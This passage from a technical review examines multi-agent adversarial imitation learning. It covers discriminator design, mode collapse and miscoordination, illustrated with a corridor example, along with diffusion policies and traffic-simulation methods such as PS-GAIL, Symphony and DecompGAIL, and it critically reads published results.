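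Training the discriminator on the learner's stored history makes the reward lag behind the learner. Suppose the experts visit a state-action pair with frequency 0.08, and the learner now does too, but its average over the stored history is 0.02. An ideal discriminator trained on that history gives a reward of log(0.08/0.02) = 1.39, while one trained only on the learner's current behaviour would give 0. The learner still has an incentive to visit the pair more often, although it already matches the experts. Jeon and colleagues do not correct for this lag and report that it did no harm.

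On the small tasks, MA-DAAC learned faster than MAGAIL and MA-AIRL but did not always finish ahead. In cooperative communication with 100 demonstrations, it scored −18.2 with decentralised discriminators, compared with −15.0 for MAGAIL and −14.8 for MA-AIRL. Its advantage was much clearer on Rover Tower, for which the table gives scores after 100,000 episodes. The expert scored 127.5 with 8 agents and 123.9 with 16, while random actions scored about −8 and −7.

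| Method and discriminator | 8 agents, 50 demonstrations | 8 agents, 200 | 16 agents, 50 | 16 agents, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGAIL, decentralised | 76.9 | 129.9 | 41.0 | 104.9 |
| MA-AIRL, decentralised | 98.3 | 131.5 | 47.5 | 108.5 |
| MA-DAAC, decentralised | 123.6 | 129.9 | 82.2 | 113.1 |
| MAGAIL, centralised | 22.7 | 81.6 | −42.2 | 9.4 |
| MA-AIRL, centralised | 13.5 | 55.2 | −5.3 | 9.3 |
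| MA-DAAC, centralised | 27.8 | 99.0 | −5.9 | 5.9 |

The choice of discriminator mattered more than the choice of method. With 16 agents and 200 demonstrations, every decentralised version scored above 100, while every centralised version scored below 10, even with better critics and stored experience. Among the decentralised versions, MA-DAAC helped most when demonstrations were scarce, but all three methods reached the expert's level with 8 agents and 200 demonstrations.

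These results support giving the critics information about all agents and each discriminator information about only one. But a discriminator's input can be too narrow. In the cooperative communication task, the speaker observes the goal's colour, which stays the same throughout an episode. Jeon and colleagues point out that a discriminator without access to the speaker's message could not distinguish a helpful speaker from a useless one.

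It is harder to say which part of MA-DAAC made the difference, because Jeon and colleagues did not test the attention critics, the stored experience and the learning rates separately. The discriminator learning rate was 0.0005 in MA-DAAC, compared with 0.01 in the MAGAIL and MA-AIRL runs. Slowing the discriminator is itself a possible remedy when it becomes certain too quickly.

The stored experience probably improved the final rewards. Jeon and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the final rewards from each run. With 8 agents, 200 demonstrations and decentralised discriminators, the original policies had all matched the expert, but new agents trained on MAGAIL's rewards scored 44.8, compared with 92.7 for MA-AIRL's and 108.9 for MA-DAAC's. Because the stored experience includes the learners' earlier mistakes, it helps the discriminators keep telling good actions from bad after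 the learners improve. The same experiments weaken the case for judging rewards by their correlation with the true ones. Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the correlations that Yu and colleagues had reported, and some rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones still produced expert-like agents.

### Several discriminators and an average neighbour: BM3IL

Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues (2020) tried to make the reward steadier in *Bayesian Multi-type Mean Field Multi-agent Imitation Learning*. Their method, BM3IL, gives each agent several discriminators and averages their rewards. Training improves each discriminator while pushing their parameters apart, so that they don't all settle on the same answer. If their errors were independent, using two discriminators would halve the variance of the reward and using four would quarter it. In practice the reduction is smaller, because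 the discriminators all learn from the same data and their errors are correlated.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of extra discriminators alone by adding them to MA-DAAC on Rover Tower with 4 and 8 agents. Two discriminators per agent made learning noticeably faster, and adding more brought only slight gains. This is one of the few remedies for an unsteady reward that researchers have tested on its own with several agents, although the published evidence is learning curves on a single task.

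The other part of BM3IL simplifies the critic. Mean-field methods replace the actions of many individuals with their average. With 50 agents and five possible actions each, there are 5⁵⁰ combinations, but the average action is only five numbers, the share of agents choosing each action. BM3IL sorts agents into types, such as commuters with the same home and workplace, and averages within each type. An attention mechanism then sets how much each type's average counts for a given agent.

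Yang and colleagues prove that the error from this simplification is at most Kε, where K measures how sharply the critic's value can change with the other agents' actions and ε measures how far individual actions lie from the weighted average. The bound is small when neighbours behave alike. If half of them swerve left and half swerve right, the average is the same as if each had picked a side by coin toss, so it doesn't tell a driver who has to get past them which way each one went.

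Yang and colleagues tested the complete method, BM3IL, on a simulated road network of Berlin with 46 road locations and 50 or 60 agents, each representing 100 vehicles travelling to work and back. BM3IL learned faster than MAGAIL, MA-DAAC and an earlier mean-field method, and its lead grew with the number of agents and types. The comparison may overstate BM3IL's advantage over MAGAIL. Yang and colleagues attribute MAGAIL's poor result to its ignoring the other agents' actions, but the critics in the original MAGAIL receive those actions, so the baseline was probably a weaker version. They acknowledge that BM3IL can't yet handle thousands of agents and hundreds of types.

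### What the convergence theorems cover

The strongest guarantees for adversarial imitation concern one agent. Among the earlier proofs that Luo and colleagues summarise, one shows that GAIL reaches a stationary point, where the gradients are zero, but the policy there need not match the expert's. Proofs that the learner matches the expert need stronger assumptions, such as independent samples and an environment with a linear structure, or an objective with a single, sharply curved peak. C-GAIL's own theorem avoids these assumptions by reducing the problem to one step.

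That theorem also treats training as a continuous flow, which Luo and colleagues list among their limitations. This assumption can hide instability caused by finite steps. In the speeding driver example, the driver would circle at a constant distance if the steps were infinitely small, and spirals outward only because they are finite.

Much less is known about training with several agents. Song and colleagues identify the policies that minimise MAGAIL's objective, but do not show that training finds them. Yang and colleagues prove that BM3IL's critic approaches the values of a Nash equilibrium to within a bounded error, under three main conditions. The agents must try every action in every situation infinitely often, and their exploration must fade over time. At every stage of learning, the equilibrium must be either the best possible outcome for every agent or a point where each agent could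 only gain if the others changed their behaviour. The third condition fails when two drivers want the same gap, because each would rather go first, and the one who does would be worse off if the other stopped giving way.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem applies only to agents learning under a fixed reward. In adversarial imitation, the discriminators change the reward every round, so the equilibrium can move before the policies reach it.

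## Why do learned agents lose variety or fail to coordinate?

A training run that settles down can still settle on the wrong behaviour. Demonstrations often contain several good ways of doing the same thing, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and each of these is a mode. Imitation can go wrong here in three ways:

- Mode collapse: an agent reproduces only some of the experts' modes.
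- Homogenisation: all the agents act alike, although the experts had different roles or styles.
- Miscoordination: each agent chooses a sensible mode, but the choices are incompatible.

A cure for one can bring on another, and a small example shows why.

### Two agents in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other in a corridor. They pass if both move to their own left or both move to their own right, and otherwise they clash. The experts both go left in half of their meetings and both go right in the other half, so they never clash, like the drivers who agreed on a side through an unrecorded signal.

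Two learners that each choose by an independent coin toss clash half the time, like drivers who each pick a side of the road at random. A discriminator that receives only one agent's action still outputs 0.5, so it can't detect these clashes.

A centralised discriminator can detect the clashes. What the learners do about them depends on how the objective measures the distance between two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

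KL(p‖q) = the sum over outcomes of p × log(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and its value depends on their order. Forward KL puts the experts' distribution first and is infinite if the learners never do something the experts do. Reverse KL puts the learners' distribution first and is infinite if the learners ever do something the experts never do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two, so it is always finite. The table gives all three for the joint behaviour in the corridor, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

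| Learners | Clashes | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 50% | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| Both always go left | 0% | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| Both follow one shared coin | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tie in the last column is exact. For the coin-tossers, the average distribution assigns probability 0.375 to each way of passing and 0.125 to each way of clashing. The KL divergence from that average is 0.288 for the experts and 0.144 for the learners, so the mean is 0.216. If both learners always go left, the two divergences swap and the mean is still 0.216.

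Independent policies cannot reach the bottom row. If the learners go left with probabilities x and y, they clash with probability x(1 − y) + y(1 − x), which is zero only when both always go left or both always go right. So however well they are trained, they must either lose a mode or sometimes clash.

### What the standard objectives favour

In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) wrote the main single-agent methods in this common form. BC minimises forward KL between the expert's and the learner's actions in the states the expert visited. AIRL minimises reverse KL between their occupancy measures, and GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those measures, minus an entropy bonus.

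In the corridor, BC therefore produces the coin-tossers, while AIRL with a centralised discriminator favours a single convention. GAIL's objective is equally low for both, but higher in between. The divergence is 0.216 when both learners go left 50 per cent of the time, 0.218 at 60 per cent and 0.233 at 85 per cent, and it returns to 0.216 only when they always go left. The coin toss and the two conventions are separate local minima, so where the learners end up depends on where they start. Song and colleagues started MAGAIL from cloned policies, which in the corridor would put the learners at the coin-toss minimum.

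Reverse KL may not favour a convention either if the experts themselves sometimes clash, because a learner that commits to one side then gains less for the variety it gives up. With independent learners, the coin toss remains the best solution under reverse KL until the experts match in more than 88 per cent of their meetings. The experts in the MA-AIRL driving example matched 73 per cent of the time, so the learners had no incentive to settle on a side.

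*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues that losing modes is often desirable. Its example is a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. A cloned policy that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles averages the two and hits the obstacle, whereas a policy that always goes left is safe.

They tested this on a choice between three actions, where the expert picks a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner had to choose among three policies: always a, always b, or a noisy mixture that sometimes picks c. Reverse KL selected a pure policy except at extreme settings of the noise, and forward KL strongly favoured the mixture. Jensen–Shannon lay in between. The calculation used for the corridor example shows that it switches to the mixture when the mixture picks c less than half the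 time. This dependence on the noise also explains why accounts of GAIL differ. Ke and colleagues group it with BC, as a method that blends modes, while Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with AIRL, as one that seeks a single mode. Either description can be right, depending on which policies are available to the learner.

The evidence for reverse KL on larger problems is weaker. On simulated control tasks, Ke and colleagues used demonstrations with only one mode and had to mix some of the true reward into training to get reliable results. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a forward-KL version of AIRL to find out why adversarial methods beat BC, and concluded that the most important factor was matching the expert's states, rather than the direction of the divergence. *f-GAIL* (2020) describes a method that learns a divergence from the demonstrations instead of fixing one in advance.

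With several agents, collapse also depends on the partners collapsing in the same way. Two robots trained together can avoid clashes by both always going left. If one of them is then paired with a person who goes left half the time, as the original experts did, it will clash in half of their meetings unless it can adapt.

The objective explains collapse only when the policy class excludes the experts' behaviour. If the learners could coordinate using a shared coin toss, they could match the experts and bring all three divergences to zero, so any collapse would have to come from the optimisation. Even a single learner that can choose at random may get stuck. Suppose it has drifted to going right once in a thousand decisions, while the expert goes right half the time. An ideal discriminator would give GAIL's learner a reward of log(1 + 500) = 6.2 for going right. But about nine in ten batches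 of 100 decisions would contain no moves to the right, so the learner would seldom receive this reward. Adversarial training is also prone to cycling, which can add to the problem.

### When all the agents act alike

Learned agents usually become too similar because of parameter sharing, which means using one network as the policy for every agent. Sharing lets each agent learn from all the others' experience, but it causes problems when two agents make the same observations and should act differently.

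Suppose two agents that share a policy reach a doorway wide enough for one, and both receive the same observations. If the policy is deterministic, both go or both wait. As *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains, training can't break this symmetry, because an update that changes one agent's behaviour changes the other's identically. A random policy does better, but if each agent independently goes with probability w, the probability that exactly one goes is 2w(1 − w), which is never more than half.

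One remedy is to include each agent's identity in its observation. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can then represent the best policy for each agent, even when the agents differ. For imitation, this works if the labels match consistent roles in the recordings, such as agent 1 always going first. If either expert might go first, the labelled agents can learn one order and lose the other, so mode collapse replaces homogenisation.

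*Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method for setting how much agents' policies differ. Each policy is the sum of a shared part and an individual deviation, and the method rescales the deviations until the measured diversity reaches a chosen value. The measure, System Neural Diversity, is zero when all the policies are identical. The agents in this work are trained on a known reward, so applying the method to imitation learning would require estimating the right amount of diversity from the demonstrations.

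### Sharing a coin

The corridor experts can coordinate because they share information that the learners lack. One shared random bit could replace that information, with both learners going left on heads and right on tails. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves the general result that if the experts' joint behaviour is a mixture of K conventions, and the agents act independently within each convention, then a shared signal of log₂ K bits, rounded up, is enough to reproduce it. For example, three bits are enough for six conventions. Each agent acts only on its own input and the public signal, without exchanging messages or observations.

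The signal helps agents coordinate only if training connects it to the modes. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) examines two separately trained generators of robot actions that receive a shared random variable. If the variable is not used to construct the training examples, the best trained model's output does not depend on it, and coordination stays at zero. Adding a penalty for disagreement produced some coordination, but fewer of the action pairs were valid.

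Agents can also choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares this with independent policies in a game where four players must all pick different numbers from one to four. Of the 256 possible combinations, 24 succeed. The turn-taking policy learned all 24, while independent policies settled on one. The experiment used a known reward, but independent policies are limited in the same way in imitation learning, because the limit is on what they can represent. Turn-taking requires agents to communicate during execution, which real drivers and robots from different makers may not be able to do.

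The model in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas* (2021) learns each agent's individual behaviour separately from a copula, a function that contains only the dependence between the agents. In the corridor, each agent's individual behaviour would be a fair coin flip, and the copula would contain all of the agreement between them. Wang, Yu and colleagues report that the model predicts agents' actions better than earlier methods on synthetic and real data. The copula describes how the agents coordinate, but to act on it they would still have to draw their actions jointly.

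### Latent codes

A latent code is a random input that selects a mode. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, added one to single-agent GAIL. The learner draws a code c at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout, and its policy is π(a|s, c). Nothing in GAIL's objective stops the policy from ignoring c, so InfoGAIL trains another network, Q, to guess the code from the learner's behaviour and rewards the policy for making the guess easy. The added term is

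E[log Q(c|behaviour)] + H(c)

H(c) is the entropy of the code, which is 0.693 for two equally likely codes. If the behaviour reveals nothing about the code, Q can only assign 0.5 to each code and the term is zero. If the behaviour always reveals the code, the term reaches its maximum of 0.693. The term is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

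Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL in a driving simulator with 80 demonstrations of human drivers overtaking another car on either side. Without labels, Q sorted 81.9 per cent of the demonstrated steps into the correct side, compared with 55.4 per cent for a standard clustering method and 90.8 per cent for a neural network trained with labels. The learned trajectories also separated clearly by code. The accuracy measures how well Q recognises the modes in the experts' data, but not how often the policy completes each manoeuvre.

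Plain GAIL failed on this task by overtaking on the right and then swinging suddenly to the left once it was past the other car. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator scoring only one state-action pair at a time. The swing produced some of the states and actions found in left-hand overtaking, although no expert had driven the whole manoeuvre that way. So a learner can mix modes over time as well as average them in a single action.

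A shared code would let the corridor learners coordinate, but if each draws its own, their choices are independent again, like separate coin tosses. *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a separate code. The method assumes that all agents share one reward function, r(s, a|z), in which the code z captures how an individual differs from the rest. A network infers z from an expert's recorded trajectory, the AIRL discriminator receives z as an input, and an extra loss trains the policy to reconstruct the trajectory from z. This addresses homogenisation, because a single network can produce both cautious and impatient drivers, but it doesn't solve the corridor problem, because the agents have no code in common.

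The tests used recordings of highway traffic and of aircraft near airports. With the codes, the average distance between generated and real trajectories fell from 5.03 to 4.93 metres for cars (2 per cent) and from 670 to 596 metres for aircraft (11 per cent). Gruver and colleagues give no spread for these figures and did not measure variety. The codes may have reduced the errors, but smaller errors don't show that the agents reproduced the range of human behaviour. Symphony, a method for simulating traffic, uses sampled goals for a similar purpose.

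### Guessing what the partner will do

Liu and colleagues tried to restore the dependence between agents with CoDAIL, a method that uses opponent modelling. Each agent trains a model of the others by supervised learning on their past actions. Before acting, it samples a guess of their next actions from this model and conditions its own action on that guess. The agent's discriminator also scores its action together with the guessed ones.

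This isn't enough in the corridor. Agent 1's model correctly predicts that its partner goes left half the time. But agent 1 can guess "left" and go left while agent 2 guesses "right" and goes right, because the two guesses are separate random draws. Given the same state, the agents' actions are still independent, so they clash as often as the coin-tossers do. In the policies that Liu and colleagues call correlated, the correlation is between an agent's action and its own guess. Guessing helps when the state carries information about the partner, such as which way the partner has started to lean.

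The particle tasks used with MAGAIL do carry such information, and CoDAIL did well on them. In the table, the reward gap is the difference between the learners' and the demonstrators' rewards. The position divergence is a KL divergence between the distributions of positions visited by an agent and its demonstrator, averaged over agents. NC-DAIL is CoDAIL without the opponent models.

| Method | Communication: reward gap | Position divergence | Navigation: reward gap | Position divergence | Keep-Away: reward gap | Position divergence |
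|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGAIL | 0.64 | 34.7 | 7.60 | 45.6 | 1.96 | 69.8 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.78 | 35.5 | 6.70 | 47.2 | 12.27 | 98.2 |
| NC-DAIL | 0.69 | 38.0 | 6.91 | 46.0 | 1.81 | 61.8 |
| CoDAIL | 0.63 | 6.4 | 6.25 | 23.1 | 0.27 | 5.7 |

In cooperative communication, MAGAIL and CoDAIL earned almost the same reward, but MAGAIL's position divergence from the experts was more than five times as large. Agents can evidently succeed at a task while moving quite differently from the experts, so reward alone is a poor test of variety. The comparison with NC-DAIL suggests that CoDAIL's lower divergence came from its opponent models rather than the joint discriminator.

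There are three reasons to be cautious about these divergences. They come from a single random seed. The demonstrators had themselves learned with opponent models, which may favor CoDAIL. The measure is also based on each agent's positions separately, so the coin-tossing agents in the corridor example would get a perfect score.

### Diffusion policies

The policies in the original GAIL and InfoGAIL driving tests output a bell curve over actions, which has only one peak. A diffusion policy can represent a distribution with many peaks. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a sequence of actions remains, so different starting noise can lead to quite different plans.

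Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *DPAIL*, combined a diffusion policy with adversarial training for a single agent. They built on an earlier method whose discriminator has the fixed form

D = p_new / (p_new + p_old)

Here p_old is the probability of a trajectory under the previous policy and p_new is its probability under the policy being trained. The discriminator D best separates expert trajectories from the old policy's when p_new equals the experts' distribution. Training the discriminator therefore produces the new policy, with no reinforcement learning step. Calculating a diffusion policy's probabilities takes too much computation, so DPAIL maximises a lower bound instead. The new network learns to predict the noise added to expert trajectories more accurately than the old network does, and the noise added to the old policy's trajectories less accurately.

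Choi and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of the modes that appeared in 50 test episodes. The table shows three of their six tasks: a half-cheetah that runs forwards or backwards, an ant that walks in four directions, and a large maze with five goals. For the half-cheetah and the ant, the score counts only the learner's best direction; for the maze, it is the share of runs that reach any goal. The last row assumes that the entropies use natural logarithms.

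| Method | Half-cheetah: score | Entropy | Ant: score | Entropy | Maze: score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cloned diffusion policy | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GAIL | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAIL | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| DPAIL | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Even use of all modes | | 0.69 | | 1.39 | | 1.61 |

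The half-cheetah trained with GAIL is a clear case of mode collapse, because it ran nearly as well as the expert but always in one direction. On the ant task, GAIL had high entropy but a score near zero, because a policy that has learned nothing stumbles in all directions. Entropy is therefore informative only when the score is also good.

The diffusion policy trained by cloning, with no discriminator, had about as much variety as DPAIL but scored lower. Averaged over all six tasks, its entropy was 0.93 against DPAIL's 0.90, and its score was 0.69 against 0.83. The variety seems to come from the kind of policy, and the adversarial training improves performance. That advantage shrank with more data, and given 20 demonstrations on the ant task, the cloned policy did about as well as DPAIL. DPAIL also takes longer to choose each action than a policy that needs only one pass through a network.

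*MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trains one diffusion policy per agent by behavior cloning, without a discriminator. Each policy receives its own agent's observations, which include the partners' positions. It plans a sequence of actions, executes the first part and then plans again.

Dong and colleagues credit some of the coordination to joint training, which sums the agents' losses. This is doubtful because each agent has its own parameters, and only its own loss depends on them, so adding agent 2's loss to the total doesn't change agent 1's gradient. Observation and replanning are more likely causes. If two agents in the corridor disagree and both redraw independently, the chance that they still disagree after five draws is 1/32. But if each copies the side its partner just chose, they keep swapping sides and never agree.

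The first test had two agents swap places around a central obstacle. The demonstrations were split equally among six modes. In two, the agents passed on opposite sides of the obstacle, and in the other four they used the same side and one gave way. The earth mover's distance measures how much one set of trajectories would have to change to match the other, so lower is better.

| Method | Runs in 100 with agents colliding | Runs in 100 hitting the obstacle | Distance from experts: agent 1 | Agent 2 |
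|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 18 | 98 | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| MAGAIL | 97 | 99 | 4.67 | 7.99 |
| Diffusion without partners' positions | 52 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| MIMIC-D | 12 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.24 |

The two diffusion methods show the corridor problem in practice. Their average distances from the experts are similar, at 1.47 and 1.37, but the agents that could not see each other collided in 52 runs, while MIMIC-D's agents collided in 12. Each agent had the right variety on its own, and the miscoordination appeared only in a measure of the pair. BC's low number of collisions between agents is misleading, because its agents averaged the modes and drove through the obstacle.

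In a simulated task, two robot arms had to lift a pot together and carry it past an obstacle, which they could pass on either side. MIMIC-D succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, and the other methods never succeeded. With real arms and a basket, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts after only 16 demonstrations. The real arms sometimes started in opposite directions and wavered before moving the same way. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that in highly symmetric settings the agents can still choose incompatible modes, and then collide or stall. Replanning gives the agents repeated chances to settle on compatible modes, but doesn't guarantee that they will in time.

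### How much of the evidence is multi-agent?

The clearest demonstrations of mode collapse, such as GAIL's half-cheetah, involve one agent. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) report a related single-agent finding in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*. They wanted to learn many different gaits from a few demonstrations. To measure variety, they divided possible gaits into cells, for example by how long each foot touches the ground, and added up the best score in every cell. Rewards from adversarial training kept pulling the learner back towards the few demonstrated gaits. However, their goal went beyond imitation, since many of the cells contained no expert behaviour.

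There is little direct evidence that MAGAIL suffers from mode collapse. Dong and colleagues describe it as prone to the problem, but their MAGAIL policies hit an obstacle in 99 of 100 runs, which suggests failed training, since a collapsed policy would repeat one good route around the obstacle. They also ran the policies deterministically, so from a fixed starting position the agents could produce only one path, however much variety they had learned. The repetitive moves that Younes and colleagues saw in their simulated fighters look more like real collapse in a multi-agent setting, but they judged the moves by eye.

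The explanation for miscoordination has stronger support. The corridor argument holds for any independent policies that receive no information about each other's choice, whatever the training method. The collisions between diffusion agents that could not see their partners fit it well. It is less clear how often practical tasks resemble the corridor. Drivers and robots usually have a few seconds to watch each other and adjust, and none of these experiments varied how much time the agents had.

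## What happens with dozens of agents in simulated traffic?

Most of the multi-agent experiments so far had fewer than 20 agents, and their experts were usually programs. Simulated traffic is the main test at a larger scale. It has recordings of human drivers, scenes with up to 128 road users, and a public benchmark that scores every method the same way.

The work is also useful for testing self-driving cars. Developers can't drive enough test miles to show statistically that a car is safe, so they also test in simulation, where the other cars should behave as human drivers would. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues note in their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) that popular simulators typically move the other cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car can't react, so if the test car brakes earlier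 than the recorded driver did, the car behind may drive into it.

### One policy for a hundred cars

Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, extended GAIL to whole highway scenes. Their method, parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), uses one policy network and one discriminator for all the cars. The demonstrations are 45 minutes of traffic filmed from above on each of two Californian highways. Each simulation starts from a recorded moment, after which the policy controls some cars and the rest follow their recorded paths. For each car it controls, the policy receives the car's own motion, its position in the lane, information about the car ahead and the readings of 20 simulated laser beams, and outputs an acceleration and a turn rate.

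With 100 controlled cars, a 20-second run gives the shared network 20,000 steps of experience, compared with 200 from a single car. But the method assumes that all drivers have the same reward function, and that a driver's reward doesn't depend on what the others do at that moment. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true of real drivers, who have different preferences and may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so.

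PS-GAIL is meant to fix a weakness of single-agent GAIL, which trains a policy to drive one car among replayed human drivers. During training, the policy never encounters other cars that make its own mistakes. When it later controls every car, one car's small error disturbs the cars around it, and covariate shift returns even though GAIL trains by interaction. PS-GAIL therefore trains with many controlled cars at once. To limit non-stationarity, it follows a curriculum that adds ten controlled cars every 200 rounds over the first 1,000 rounds, then fine-tunes with 100 cars for another 200.

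In tests with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded trajectories than single-agent GAIL and had fewer collisions, less hard braking and less off-road driving. As the number of controlled cars rose, single-agent GAIL's error grew rapidly, while PS-GAIL's grew much more slowly. These results appear as graphs averaged over three training runs, and they do not separate the effect of the curriculum from that of training with many cars.

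### Penalties for crashes

PS-GAIL's cars still crashed and left the road too often. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) introduced reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL), which adds explicit penalties to the discriminator's reward. A car receives a penalty of R for colliding or going more than 0.1 metres off the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. A smoother version starts to penalise a car half a metre before the road's edge and at a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so the penalty begins before the car leaves the road or brakes too hard. They searched values of R up to 5,000 and chose 2,000 for the abrupt penalties and 1,000 for the smooth ones.

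RAIL reduced all three kinds of bad driving, as expected, since it penalised them directly. Lane changes, gaps between cars and the distribution of speeds also moved closer to the human data, which is better evidence for the method because RAIL did not penalise them directly. However, the penalties make the behaviour depend partly on the designers' judgement. Human drivers sometimes brake hard for good reason, and a learner that strictly avoids penalised actions can't reproduce this.

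The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the discriminator is optimal in every round and that every policy update improves the objective. Those assumptions exclude most of the instability seen in practice. The analysis is more informative about parameter sharing. If the recorded drivers behave differently, the shared policy learns an average of their behavior.

Both papers measured imitation partly by the distance between each simulated car and its recorded counterpart. This measure is doubtful over 20 seconds. As the RAIL paper notes, two nearly identical traffic scenes can become very different within seconds, so even a perfect model of human drivers would drift away from the recording. Later work relies more on comparing distributions of behaviour.

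### Keeping different routes and styles

*Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a project at the self-driving company Waymo, used the discriminator to filter simulations as well as to train the policy. At test time, Symphony runs 16 versions of a scene in parallel. Every two seconds, it takes the discriminator's score for each car's least realistic moment and adds up these scores over all the cars. It then replaces the worse half of the versions with copies of the better half.

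Filtering makes the traffic more realistic but can cause mode collapse. Suppose four of the 16 versions have a car turning right at a junction, and the discriminator rates those four slightly below the rest. The first round of filtering deletes all four, so the car never turns right in the remaining versions, even if a quarter of human drivers would.

To preserve variety, Symphony chooses each car's route before the filtering starts. A separate network, trained on the recorded routes, samples one for each car, and all 16 versions use the same routes. Filtering can then affect how cars drive a route but not how often they take it. The discriminator also receives the route, so it judges whether the driving is realistic for a car going that way. In experiments on public and private Waymo data, Symphony's agents were more realistic and more diverse than several baselines. Fixing the routes doesn't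 protect other kinds of variety, though, such as cautious and impatient ways of making the same turn.

Reproducing different driving styles needs a different method. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a test with four types of simulated driver on an oval track, including aggressive drivers and tailgaters. Plain GAIL kept the styles distinct for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average driver. InfoGAIL draws its latent code at random, so a car recorded as aggressive might turn passive when the policy takes over. A variant called Burn-InfoGAIL avoids this by inferring the code from the driver's recorded behaviour just before the handover, and it had the lowest error over the longest period.

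### How the Waymo benchmark scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is now the standard public test. Each scene comes with a map and one second of recorded motion. The method under test has to simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The benchmark then measures how probable the recorded future is, based on those 32 simulations.

Since the probability of an entire scene is intractable, the benchmark breaks it into separate statistics. The 2025 version has ten, in three groups:

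- Motion: speed, acceleration, and their counterparts for turning.
- Interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision.
- Map: distance to the road's edge, driving off the road, and running red lights.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that the benchmark builds a histogram of each statistic from the simulations and uses it to estimate the likelihood of the recorded value. If a car's recorded speed falls in a bin that contains 8 of the 32 simulated speeds, its likelihood is about 0.25. The overall realism score is a weighted average of the results, between 0 and 1. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), collisions count for more than most of the other statistics because they are safety failures.

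Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. If human drivers choose between two speeds equally often in some situation, a simulator that has learned this exactly still gives the recorded speed a likelihood of 0.5. A score of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that traffic is 78 per cent realistic. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a widely used simulator based on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version.

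A model can score higher on realism and still drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained on 52 days of human driving with policies that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. The human-data model scored 0.755 for realism and the best self-play policy 0.725, but the human-data model crashed more often and completed fewer of its trips. The benchmark also scores only selected road users in each scene, so it can miss misbehaviour by the others.

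### When a neighbour's crash lowers a good driver's score

Guo and colleagues trace the instability of PS-GAIL to cars that lose reward because of their neighbours' mistakes. For example, if a car drives normally while two of its neighbours crash into each other, the discriminator gives that car a low score because human recordings contain almost no crashes nearby.

The problem gets worse in dense traffic. They describe the discriminator's score as the sum of four parts:

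- how well the car's motion fits the map;
- how well it fits each neighbour's motion;
- how the neighbours' motions fit the map and one another;
- more complicated combinations of all these.

The car has little control over the third part, which also grows fastest. With n neighbours, n pairs include the car and n(n − 1)/2 do not. Five neighbours produce 10 pairs without the car, ten produce 45, and thirty produce 435. If each of these pairs added independent noise of the same size, the variance of the score would grow roughly with the square of the number of neighbours, and its standard deviation with the number itself.

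DecompGAIL removes the last two parts by restricting what each piece of the discriminator receives. One piece takes car i's motion and the map and outputs a score Sᵢ. Another takes the motions of car i and a single neighbour j, without the map or any third car, and outputs Iᵢⱼ. Both scores are probabilities that the behaviour came from human drivers. The car's own reward is

rᵢ = −log(1 − Sᵢ) − the sum over neighbours j of wᵢⱼ log(1 − Iᵢⱼ)

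The weight wᵢⱼ = α exp(−dᵢⱼ/β), where α and β are constants, shrinks as the distance dᵢⱼ between the cars grows. The reward is GAIL's usual one, applied once to the map and once to each neighbour.

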